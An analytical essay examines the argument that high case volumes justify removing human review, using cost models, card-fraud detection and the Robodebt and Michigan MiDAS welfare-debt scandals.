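# The argument from volume for taking people out of review

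## What the argument says and what it assumes

Banks, benefit agencies, insurers, online platforms and AI companies make more decisions than their staff could ever review one by one. Many let a machine decide and show people few or none of the cases. The usual justification is the argument from volume: there are too many cases for people to check, so a machine should decide without a person checking. A case is anything that needs a decision, such as a card payment, a benefit claim, a job application or a change to a program. The machine replaces individual review, in which a person examines each case before or soon after the decision takes effect.

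Factory managers had the same problem with parts on an assembly line, and the rule statisticians worked out for them still applies to much of what follows.

### The steps

Most people who use the argument state it in one sentence. Written out, it has six steps:

1. There are more cases than the available staff have time to read.
2. So people cannot read every case before it takes effect.
3. Every case still needs a decision on time, and a machine can supply one that is accurate enough.
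4. So a machine should decide, and people should see only some of the cases.
5. Whatever people would find in those cases is not worth the cost of looking.
6. So no person need look at all.

Steps 2, 4 and 6 are conclusions, each stronger than the one before. Volume, introduced in step 1, takes the argument only as far as step 2. Getting from there to a machine that decides requires the claim about accuracy in step 3 and a reason to rule out the other things an organisation can do with a queue it cannot clear, such as hiring, letting cases wait or accepting fewer of them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers software teams whose AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer) write code faster than anyone can review it. It presents three options: slow the agents down, make someone answerable for whole batches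 of changes instead of single ones, or accept that the system acts on its own and hold the organisation liable for the results. The argument from volume leads to the third option and leaves out the other two.

Many designers of AI systems stop at step 4. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), for example, proposes that routine work should run by itself within declared limits and that people should step in where an action is irreversible or the instructions are unclear. A few writers go on to step 6. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) cites legal commentators who want people out of the loop altogether in some areas of law because they think human oversight creates more problems than benefits. It also predicts that company directors' oversight will erode as machines surpass people at more tasks, including monitoring. Those claims are about how well people and machines do the work. The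 number of cases doesn't affect them, since a sample of a thousand cases takes the same time to read whether it is drawn from a million or a billion.

### What reading everything would cost

Reviewing a million cases a day at two minutes each would take about 33,300 hours, or some 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At $25 an hour, that would cost about $833,000 a day, or roughly $300 million a year, which is 83 cents a case. That would be an absurd amount to spend on a comment under a holiday photo but a trivial amount for a $3,000 hospital bill. So "impossible" often means that review would cost more than we are willing to pay, which is a different claim and needs a different defence.

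If a decision has to be made within a fraction of a second, no amount of spending on staff would let a person read the case first, though someone could still read it afterwards. Average workloads can also hide periods when there are too many cases to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system that sent uncertain events to people, and on one data set an average of 24.1% of events needed review. A team able to review 30% would have enough capacity on average, yet the load exceeded that limit in 8.8% of the simulated periods. Where cases queue, reading one also delays every case behind it, which reviewers' wages don't reflect. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this delay and finds that a reviewer facing a long queue should accept drafts unchecked that would be worth checking on a quiet day.

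An organisation that will not pay for 4,200 readers may hire 420 and keep the rule that a person approves every case. Each reader then has 12 seconds per case. The result is nominal review, in which a person formally approves decisions without the time, information or power to judge them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L the reading time each one needs and C the reading time available. If V × L stays above C, either some cases go unread or each is read less carefully. Romanchuk and Bondar reach the same result and add that it does not show in the records, because an approval produces the same log entry whether the reader read the case carefully or glanced at a green tick.

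Both papers derive this from assumptions, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. Naito does cite some measured support from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid. It is much less clear how quickly review decays in other kinds of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. The reviewer also becomes a "moral crumple zone", a phrase *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) borrows from the researcher Madeleine Elish, and takes the blame for a system that nobody in that position could control. *READY or Not* (2026) says that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

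### When reading a case is worth the money

Suppose the budget is open. Reading a case is then worthwhile when

(chance the machine is wrong) × (chance the reader notices) × (harm of the error) > cost of reading.

If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the reader notices half of the errors, and each error does $500 of harm, reading a case saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 = $2.50 and costs 83 cents. On these figures the organisation should read all million cases a day, and "too many to check" is false. Reading would cost more than it saves only if the machine erred in fewer than about one case in 300.

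The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a version of this test, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the damage a bad part does later. If the share of bad parts is above that ratio, it inspects every part, and if the share is below, it inspects none. In one of Deming's examples, a department store can check a transaction for 25 cents and a mistake costs $500 to correct later, so the break-even point is one mistake in 2,000 transactions. The store makes one in 1,000, so it should check every transaction. The rule holds only while the process is stable, so "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that it is. People tend to drop this condition when they borrow the rule. Deming hoped that better processes would make full inspection unnecessary, but Papadakis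 tested the rule against examples from manufacturing and found several in which full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

Deming's answer is to inspect all the parts or none, because the parts are alike. Cases about people rarely are, which is the better reason to have people review only some of them. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.1%, reading a case still costs 83 cents but saves only 25 cents on a $500 case, compared with $2.50 on a $5,000 case. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the general rule that, when a budget covers a fixed number of cases, people should get those with the largest expected saving, and fewer cases if the saving runs out. The proof requires good estimates of where the machine is likely to be wrong.

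Readers also make mistakes, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for them in its test. Review wins when c + rL < (1 − q)L, where c is the cost of reading, L the loss from an error, q the chance that the machine is right and r the chance that an error remains after review. With the figures above, that is $0.83 + $2.50 = $3.33 against $5.00, so review still wins. But if the reader also wrongly overturns one correct decision in 200, at the same $500 each, expected harm rises by about $2.48 per case and review is no longer worthwhile.

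The least certain number in the test is the chance that the reader notices an error. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, lowers that chance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error, overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out and following the machine when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the cost test uses 19.8% instead of 50%, the saving drops from $2.50 to 99 cents, barely above the cost of reading. The experimenters simulated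 the AI and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a clinic.

Volume makes this worse, because high workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, as *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes. An accurate machine also makes it worse, because people get used to answering "fine" when bad cases are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking a majority vote of up to seven students increased the misses, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most voters make. The students were not pathologists, but cancerous images were also ten times as common in that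 test as errors are in the example above.

### Kinds of error

"The machine is wrong" covers two different events. A false positive is a harmless case that the system treats as a violation, fraud or danger. A miss, or false negative, is a bad case that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are bad. Suppose it is 1% of the million, and the system flags 20,000 cases:

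| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 12,000 | 978,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are bad, here 8,000 of 20,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of all bad cases that the system finds, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. The system flags only 1.2% of the harmless cases, but most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because the base rate is so low that even this small share of the harmless cases outnumbers the bad cases it finds. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because this system is wrong 14,000 times, or 1.4%, while a system that let everything through would catch nobody but be wrong only 10,000 times.

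### The unstated premises

The argument assumes that volume is fixed, but often someone chose it. A company that runs a hundred AI agents in parallel can run fifty instead, and an institution that receives submissions can limit them, as the preprint server arXiv did in 2026 when it allowed each submitter two a month. Naito's calculations support limiting volume over hiring reviewers where the load keeps growing, because at 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito concedes, though, that the burden of limits can fall on disadvantaged applicants. A cap that suits a journal would also be hard to justify for cases brought to a court.

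The budget for review can change, as the volume can, and it tends to depend on who pays for the errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes such a change in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, while the states decided who got them. From October 2027, a state that gets 6% or more of its payments wrong, by value, must pay part of the cost, which could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states. States now have a strong reason to pay staff to double-check cases before the money goes out. The effort of reading can also change. *The Checking Problem* (2026) advises regulated firms to ask vendors whether a tool's citations are traceable and whether it signals when it is wrong, because these properties determine how much work review takes.

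The argument also assumes that the machine is accurate enough. Nobody can apply the cost test without an error rate, and Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the rate comes only from audited work. An organisation that stops checking can therefore no longer measure the rate that justified stopping. Underestimating the rate can also let errors through. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked far fewer figures when it was told that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they were. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result comes from one AI model and may not apply to people. Even a falling error rate is not enough if volume rises faster. In Naito's example, a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so it approves 50% more harmful products than before.

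The argument also assumes that errors can be undone. The $500 in the cost test assumes that money can make up for an error, and it is hard to say what the figure should be for a missed cancer or a wrongful arrest. Legislators sometimes require human review without applying a cost test. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, forbids users of remote biometric identification from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, however many matches there are. Governments can exempt police and border agencies where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The rule does not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

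Last, someone has to notice the errors, and the people they hurt may not know that a decision was made. Naito mentions patients and litigants who suffer from a faulty approval and never appear before the institution that gave it. The institution's own error count can fall because readers are missing more errors. If the machine makes 10,000 errors a day and readers notice half, the log shows 5,000. If tired readers notice a fifth, it shows 2,000, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

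### Four places for a human reader

A person can read every case. Only a reviewer in this position can stop any error before it does harm. In principle that reviewer sees everything in the table above, but how much they actually see depends on the time they have.

A person can instead read a random sample of all cases, flagged or not. A thousand such cases would cost about $833 to read and would contain, on average, 12 false positives and two misses. The reader sees both kinds of error in their true proportions, though how firmly one can generalise from two misses is a statistical question. Reading the sample does not help people whose cases it leaves out. SNAP has used a sample like this for years. Each month state administrators draw households at random, and state auditors then re-interview them and gather fresh information about their circumstances.

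Flagged cases are those that a machine or a complaint has picked out for a person to examine. Reading all 20,000 flagged cases would cost about $16,700 a day, and a careful reader could clear the 12,000 harmless ones. But the 2,000 misses were never flagged, so reading the flagged cases more carefully won't find them. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews, adding AI flags to a statistical risk score made review about seven times cheaper than using the score alone, assuming that the AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. But the simulated AI could not flag income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, because that income leaves no trace in the file. Auditors who re-interview a random household have a chance of finding it.

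In an appeals process, a human reviewer sees a decision only after it has been made, and only if the affected person contests it. Someone whose payment the system wrongly blocked may appeal, but a fraudster whose payment went through will not, so appeals reveal false positives and almost never false negatives. They reveal only some of the false positives, because a person has to know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong and have the time to contest it. A low number of appeals could mean that the system is accurate, or that the people it harms do not know they can appeal.

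## Card payments screened in milliseconds

The argument from volume is most convincing for card payments in shops. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the EU, Iceland and Norway, or roughly 3,500 a second. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take some 420,000 people working at any given moment, day and night, and customers would still have to wait at the till. The volume comes from people buying things rather than from a choice the banks made, and a bank could cap it only by stopping customers from paying with their cards.

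### From request to decision

A payment starts with a request from the shop's terminal or website to the company that issued the card, usually a bank. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the checks that follow, using a system modelled on the one their industrial partner ran. The first checks are whether the PIN is right, the card is active and the balance is high enough. Blocking rules come next, such as "refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website". The real rules are secret, so this example is the researchers' own. Investigators write the rules, so people do shape the decisions, but in advance and for whole classes of payment at once. A blocking rule must run almost instantly and hardly ever stop an honest customer. It uses only the details in the request, not the card's history.

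In this system, a payment that passes the rules goes through and is analysed more thoroughly afterwards. Software compares the payment with the cardholder's usual amounts, shops and locations. Hand-written scoring rules then give it a fraud score, for instance 0.95 if the previous payment was on another continent less than an hour earlier. A statistical model trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. High scores raise alerts, and investigators phone some of the cardholders to ask whether they made the payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a similar arrangement, in which a real-time check must finish within a hundred milliseconds and a slower, more accurate check follows once the payment is complete.

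The bank can also challenge the cardholder before deciding, typically by sending a one-time passcode to their phone. EU law requires such a check for many electronic payments but lets banks skip it when their software rates a payment as low-risk. In 2024 this exemption accounted for about 29% of the remote card payments (mostly online purchases) that went through without the check. Fraud made up 0.08% to 0.09% of the money spent under the exemption, about the same share as for remote card payments in general, although some of those had the protection of a challenge.

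A challenge is a kind of human review in which the reviewer is the cardholder, the one person who knows whether the payment is genuine. It can still fail if criminals trick people into handing over their passcodes, which UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* as a prevalent way of compromising cards.

### A hundred cards a day

The larger of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' two data sets contains more than 54 million online payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. About 0.2% were fraudulent, or some 360 a day, sometimes several on one card. The researchers agreed with their partner to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. An investigator who confirms a fraud by phone blocks the card and looks through its other recent payments, so one call can uncover several frauds. But the call may come from a few minutes to several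 days after the alert.

Fraud is much rarer among card payments than bad cases were in the previous section's example, so an even larger share of alerts is false. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. It raises 800 true alerts and 4,995 false ones, so its precision is 800 out of 5,795, or about 14%. The table applies the same invented detector to other base rates, two of them from the EBA and ECB's figures for 2024.

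| Fraudulent payments per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data) | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% |
| 1,000 (invented example) | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 680 (European remote card payments) | 544 | 4,997 | 10% |
| 150 (all European card payments) | 120 | 4,999 | 2% |

The European rates count only fraud that went through, so the share of attempted payments that are fraudulent must be somewhat higher.

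Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the bank sends a text message, 4,995 honest customers have to confirm a purchase. If it declines the payment, the cost test from the previous section applies. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was €76 in 2024, so stopping 800 of them saves about €61,000, or €12 for each honest customer turned away. On these figures, declining is worthwhile if a wrong decline does less than €12 of harm on average. (The threshold is higher if stopping one fraud prevents more on the same card.) Harm below €12 seems plausible when someone with a second card is making a €36 purchase, the European average, but much less plausible when someone is stranded at a petrol station abroad.

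If an alert leads to a phone call, false alerts use up investigators' time, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts when too many are false. These are reasons to keep the queue short. But detection improved when investigators could check more than 100 cards a day, because the result of each check also helps train the model. The researchers suggest that companies weigh this benefit against the cost of hiring more investigators.

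### Answers that come late

When no investigator checks a payment, the bank has to wait for the cardholder to report a problem. Someone who finds a strange payment on a statement can dispute it, and the bank may then reclaim the money from the shop's bank, a reversal known as a chargeback. This can be slow, because some people hardly ever check their statements and the paperwork takes time. After perhaps a month without a dispute, the bank counts the payment as honest. A fraud that neither the software nor the cardholder noticed therefore enters the training data as an honest payment.

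The delay matters because shopping habits and criminals' methods both change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a model trained on labels that arrived a week late with an ideal model that had correct labels for every recent payment, information no bank could have. The ideal model was better at finding fraud.

A bank could avoid the delay by training only on investigators' answers, which arrive quickly. But investigators see only payments that already looked suspicious, so a model trained this way learns little about ordinary shopping. In the experiments, such a model put more real frauds among its top alerts than a model trained on the late labels did, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments as a whole. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely see, made its top alerts less accurate. Training one model on investigators'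 answers and another on the late labels, then averaging their estimates, worked better. In a test that joined up months far apart to imitate a sudden change in behaviour, the combined model's precision fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for the model trained only on late labels.

Checking some payments at random would make the investigators' answers more representative. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably honest, and each such check would replace a check on a riskier payment. A hundred payments drawn at random each day from the study's data would contain, on average, one fraud every five days.

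### Payments that never happen

When a bank declines a payment, no money moves, so there is nothing to dispute and the bank doesn't learn whether the customer was honest. This is the problem of selective labels, which arises when the true outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. An employer has the same problem with rejected job applicants, whom it never sees at work.

In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, the model scores and learns from authorised payments only, so its training data won't show when a blocking rule stops honest customers' payments. Investigators remove rules that cause too many false alarms, but they would have to hear about a blocking rule's false alarms from customers.

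A bank could estimate how often it turns honest people away by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise decline and seeing which ones customers dispute. With the invented detector, 100 such payments would include about 14 frauds, costing roughly €1,050 at the European average, a modest price for the estimate. A challenge would cost even less, since a customer who passes it has probably shown that the alert was false.

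Official statistics cover missed fraud in far more detail than false declines, on which they have very little. In Europe, 17 million fraudulent card payments went through in 2024, which was 0.015% of payments by number and 0.033% by value. In the UK, criminals stole £594.9 million through card fraud in 2025, about 5.7p of every £100 spent, and UK Finance reports that banks prevented a further £1.33 billion. Neither set of headline figures includes the honest payments that banks refused. The figure for prevented fraud is also accurate only if the banks were right about the payments they stopped.

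Without a count of false declines, we can still compare possible rates with the number of successful frauds. If banks wrongly declined 0.1% of honest card payments in Europe, that would be about 111 million a year, more than six for every successful fraud. There would be fewer false declines than successful frauds only if the rate were below about 0.015%.

### Who pays for which error

A wrongly declined payment inconveniences the customer and may lose the shop a sale. The bank loses its fee on that purchase, and may lose the customer if this happens often. Who pays for a missed fraud depends on the refund rules. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Across the EU, Iceland and Norway, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, but the share ranged from about 12% in some countries to 87% or more in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that countries may differ in how they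 define payment authorisation and gross negligence by the customer.

Having to refund fraud gives a bank a good reason to catch it but no reason to avoid false declines. It may even encourage false declines, because declining a doubtful payment protects the bank's money while others bear most of the harm. In the example above, the bank keeps the €61,000, and most of the harm falls on the 4,995 honest customers and the shops. The bank could go on declining payments well past the point where doing so causes more harm overall than it prevents.

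The UK has extended refunds to bank transfers, where customers elsewhere in Europe still bear most of the losses (about 85% in 2024). *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, by the consumer organisation Which?, explains that since October 2024 British banks have had to refund people tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000 a case. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. UK Finance objects that refunds do not stop the fraud and that online platforms, where 66% of these cases begin, should pay too. It represents the banks that pay the refunds, but a platform that bears none of the loss does have less reason to remove a scam. Receiving banks now have a reason to look for customers who collect money for criminals, and closing the account is an easy way to deal with a customer they suspect.

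### When a mistake is hard to undo

For ordinary purchases, the argument for letting a machine decide largely holds up. A customer whose payment is wrongly declined can answer a text message, try again or use another card, which is far easier than contesting an automated finding of welfare fraud. A customer who has lost money has a strong reason to report it. Even so, the argument justifies automation only up to step 4, where a machine decides and people see some of the cases. Investigators still write rules and check alerts, and cardholders still answer challenges and dispute payments.

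Losses become known only if somebody notices them, and they may be getting harder to notice. The average loss per case of UK card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record. Cardholders are more likely to overlook small payments than large ones, and the EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may keep amounts low to avoid detection.

False declines may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If all 4,995 false alerts in the example fell on the 1% of customers whose habits the software rates as most unusual, half of those customers' payments would be flagged, and the overall rate would still be 0.5%. Someone who often travels, or who shares a card account with a relative abroad, could trip the same rule every week. Customers like these may stop using the card, and the bank's error rate then falls because they have left.

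Closing an account does more damage than declining a payment, and the bank is less likely to discover a mistake. The customer may lose the means to receive wages and pay rent, and the closed account will have no later payments to show that the suspicion was wrong. A bank also closes far fewer accounts than it screens payments, and rarely has to act within a hundred milliseconds. The volume and speed of card payments therefore don't justify closing an account without a person reviewing the case first.

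## Welfare debts raised by data matching

Two agencies used the argument from volume to take their staff out of the process of looking for welfare overpayments from years ago, even though this work doesn't need the almost immediate answer that a shop needs about a card payment. Australia's Department of Human Services did so in the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency between 2013 and 2015 with a computer system called MiDAS.

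### The backlog in Australia

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year. The department compared the two records by computer. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported their earnings and been overpaid.

The comparison produced far more mismatches than staff could review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an inquiry into six people involved in the scheme, quotes officials' emails about what to do. In October 2014 one official wrote that a meeting had led to options for "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". A month later another reported mismatches for 260,000 people in a single financial year, with enough staff to review about 30,000 of them.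 A draft proposal that December covered 866,857 mismatches from three earlier years that nobody had started on, which would have taken about 29 years to clear at 30,000 a year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023; overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) describes how staff reviewed files before the scheme. They picked the files most likely to contain a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each one, asked the recipient to explain the mismatch and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme. Four in five came after the start of 2017, when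 the press was already running many stories about false debts.

The department chose much of this volume. It had previously checked one year at a time but now went back about five years. Staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thinks they had probably found most of the overpaid money. The remaining mismatches were the ones staff had ranked lower, so false alarms were probably more common among them.

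### A year's pay divided by 26

A mismatch used to be a reason for an officer to look at a file, but under the new method it became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. An official's email described the change as an automatic calculation "without verification from employers".

The department had used that verification to find out what a person earned in each fortnight, which by law their benefit depended on. The tax office often had only a total for the year. The new system averaged this total, dividing it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

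Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The year's pay is A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
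|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not relevant | A$50 |

This person reported everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed. The calculation still shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The department usually added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the false debt to A$6,435.

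Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work. Justice Murphy, who approved the first legal settlement in 2021, thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*.

Some officials saw the problem. At the end of October 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, began asking its own advisers about averaging. Its policy advisers replied a week later that the method did not comply with the law and that they could not see how anyone would defend it in court, particularly when the government had the power to ask employers for the real figures. The department's lawyers raised the same doubt more cautiously in December. An internal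 analysis that month found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while that department and another were preparing the proposal. It found that another official had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its debts were accurate on the information available. The Commission judged both officials' conduct to be seriously corrupt and found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

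### Unanswered letters

The department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the mismatch online. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond that way. If recipients did not reply, or could not explain the mismatch to the department's satisfaction, it averaged their pay and raised a debt. This shifted the burden of proof from officers to recipients, who had to disprove debts from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business or would not help.

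A bank that sends a cardholder a passcode also relies on the person affected to check the transaction. But the cardholder is usually in the middle of the purchase and can answer without finding old documents.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. Many were former recipients, contacted at addresses they might have left or through online accounts they had no reason to check. Some of those who replied made their position worse by confirming their total income for the year, which was correct. The letter had not warned them that the department would spread that total over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

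Few people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn government decisions. The notices did not explain the calculation, so people struggled to see what to dispute. Some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission has no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt.

The tribunal's figures show how easily an agency could mistake this silence for accuracy. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The government claimed debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement.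 That is about one adverse decision for every 1,000 people, which a manager could report as an error rate of 0.1%. Yet 79% of the decisions that took a position on averaging went against it. That isn't the true error rate either, since people who appeal are not a random sample, but the 0.1% is far more misleading because it treats the debt of everyone who stayed silent as correct.

### Rulings that settled one case at a time

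In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that he made four more rulings against the scheme that year. The department followed the tribunal's orders for each successful applicant but kept averaging everyone else's income.

The department could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. The department never appealed to the second level, where decisions usually became public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". People with the same kind of debt therefore had little chance of learning that others had already won.

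The argument from volume came up again when the Royal Commission asked the manager of the department's appeals branch about Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she had not read it and that she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, fewer than one a week. The staff had other work, but they did not need to read all 13,000. One person could have read the decisions the department lost and noted the reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or raising important ones with senior officials.

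Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. The department tried to dispose of the first by recalculating the debt as zero, which might have avoided a ruling. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone that November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

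A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant, and the president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou thinks these rules would have forced the government to address the matter by March 2017. They still depend on agencies accepting the tribunal's decisions. In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another set of debts, which involved a different way of spreading income. It said it would apply its own reading of the law rather than the one in a recent tribunal decision.

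### What the scheme cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 people, by Beach's figures. In 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at A$746 million.

A class action first settled in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million the following year. Evidence from the Royal Commission then supported a more serious claim, that officials and ministers had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. The lawyers appealed against the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called it potentially the largest class action settlement in the country's history. The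 court approved it in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* reports that the scheme instead cost A$565.2 million, a figure that predates the second settlement. The saving on staff was also smaller than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

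### Fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS went further than Robodebt, because it produced findings of fraud as well as debts. Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case that reached an appeals court in 2019, said that when the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, they said, the system made a finding of fraud by default. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer looked at the account.

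State law at the time allowed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. The computer alone had made the finding in more than 20,000 of those cases. The review found that 93% of the computer-made findings were wrong, Associated Press (2017) reported. One cause was a data-import fault that often left the $47 million system without information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

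Staff had played some part in the other 28,000 or so cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as the Australians had done over a year, and so concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they said they had not. Having a person involved did not correct this bad method. The gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of case.

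Some claimants whose debts were reversed may still have received too much, because the agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often failed to. In another 15% of reversals, though, the agency had managed to contact the claimant and learned something new, which it could have tried to do before accusing anyone.

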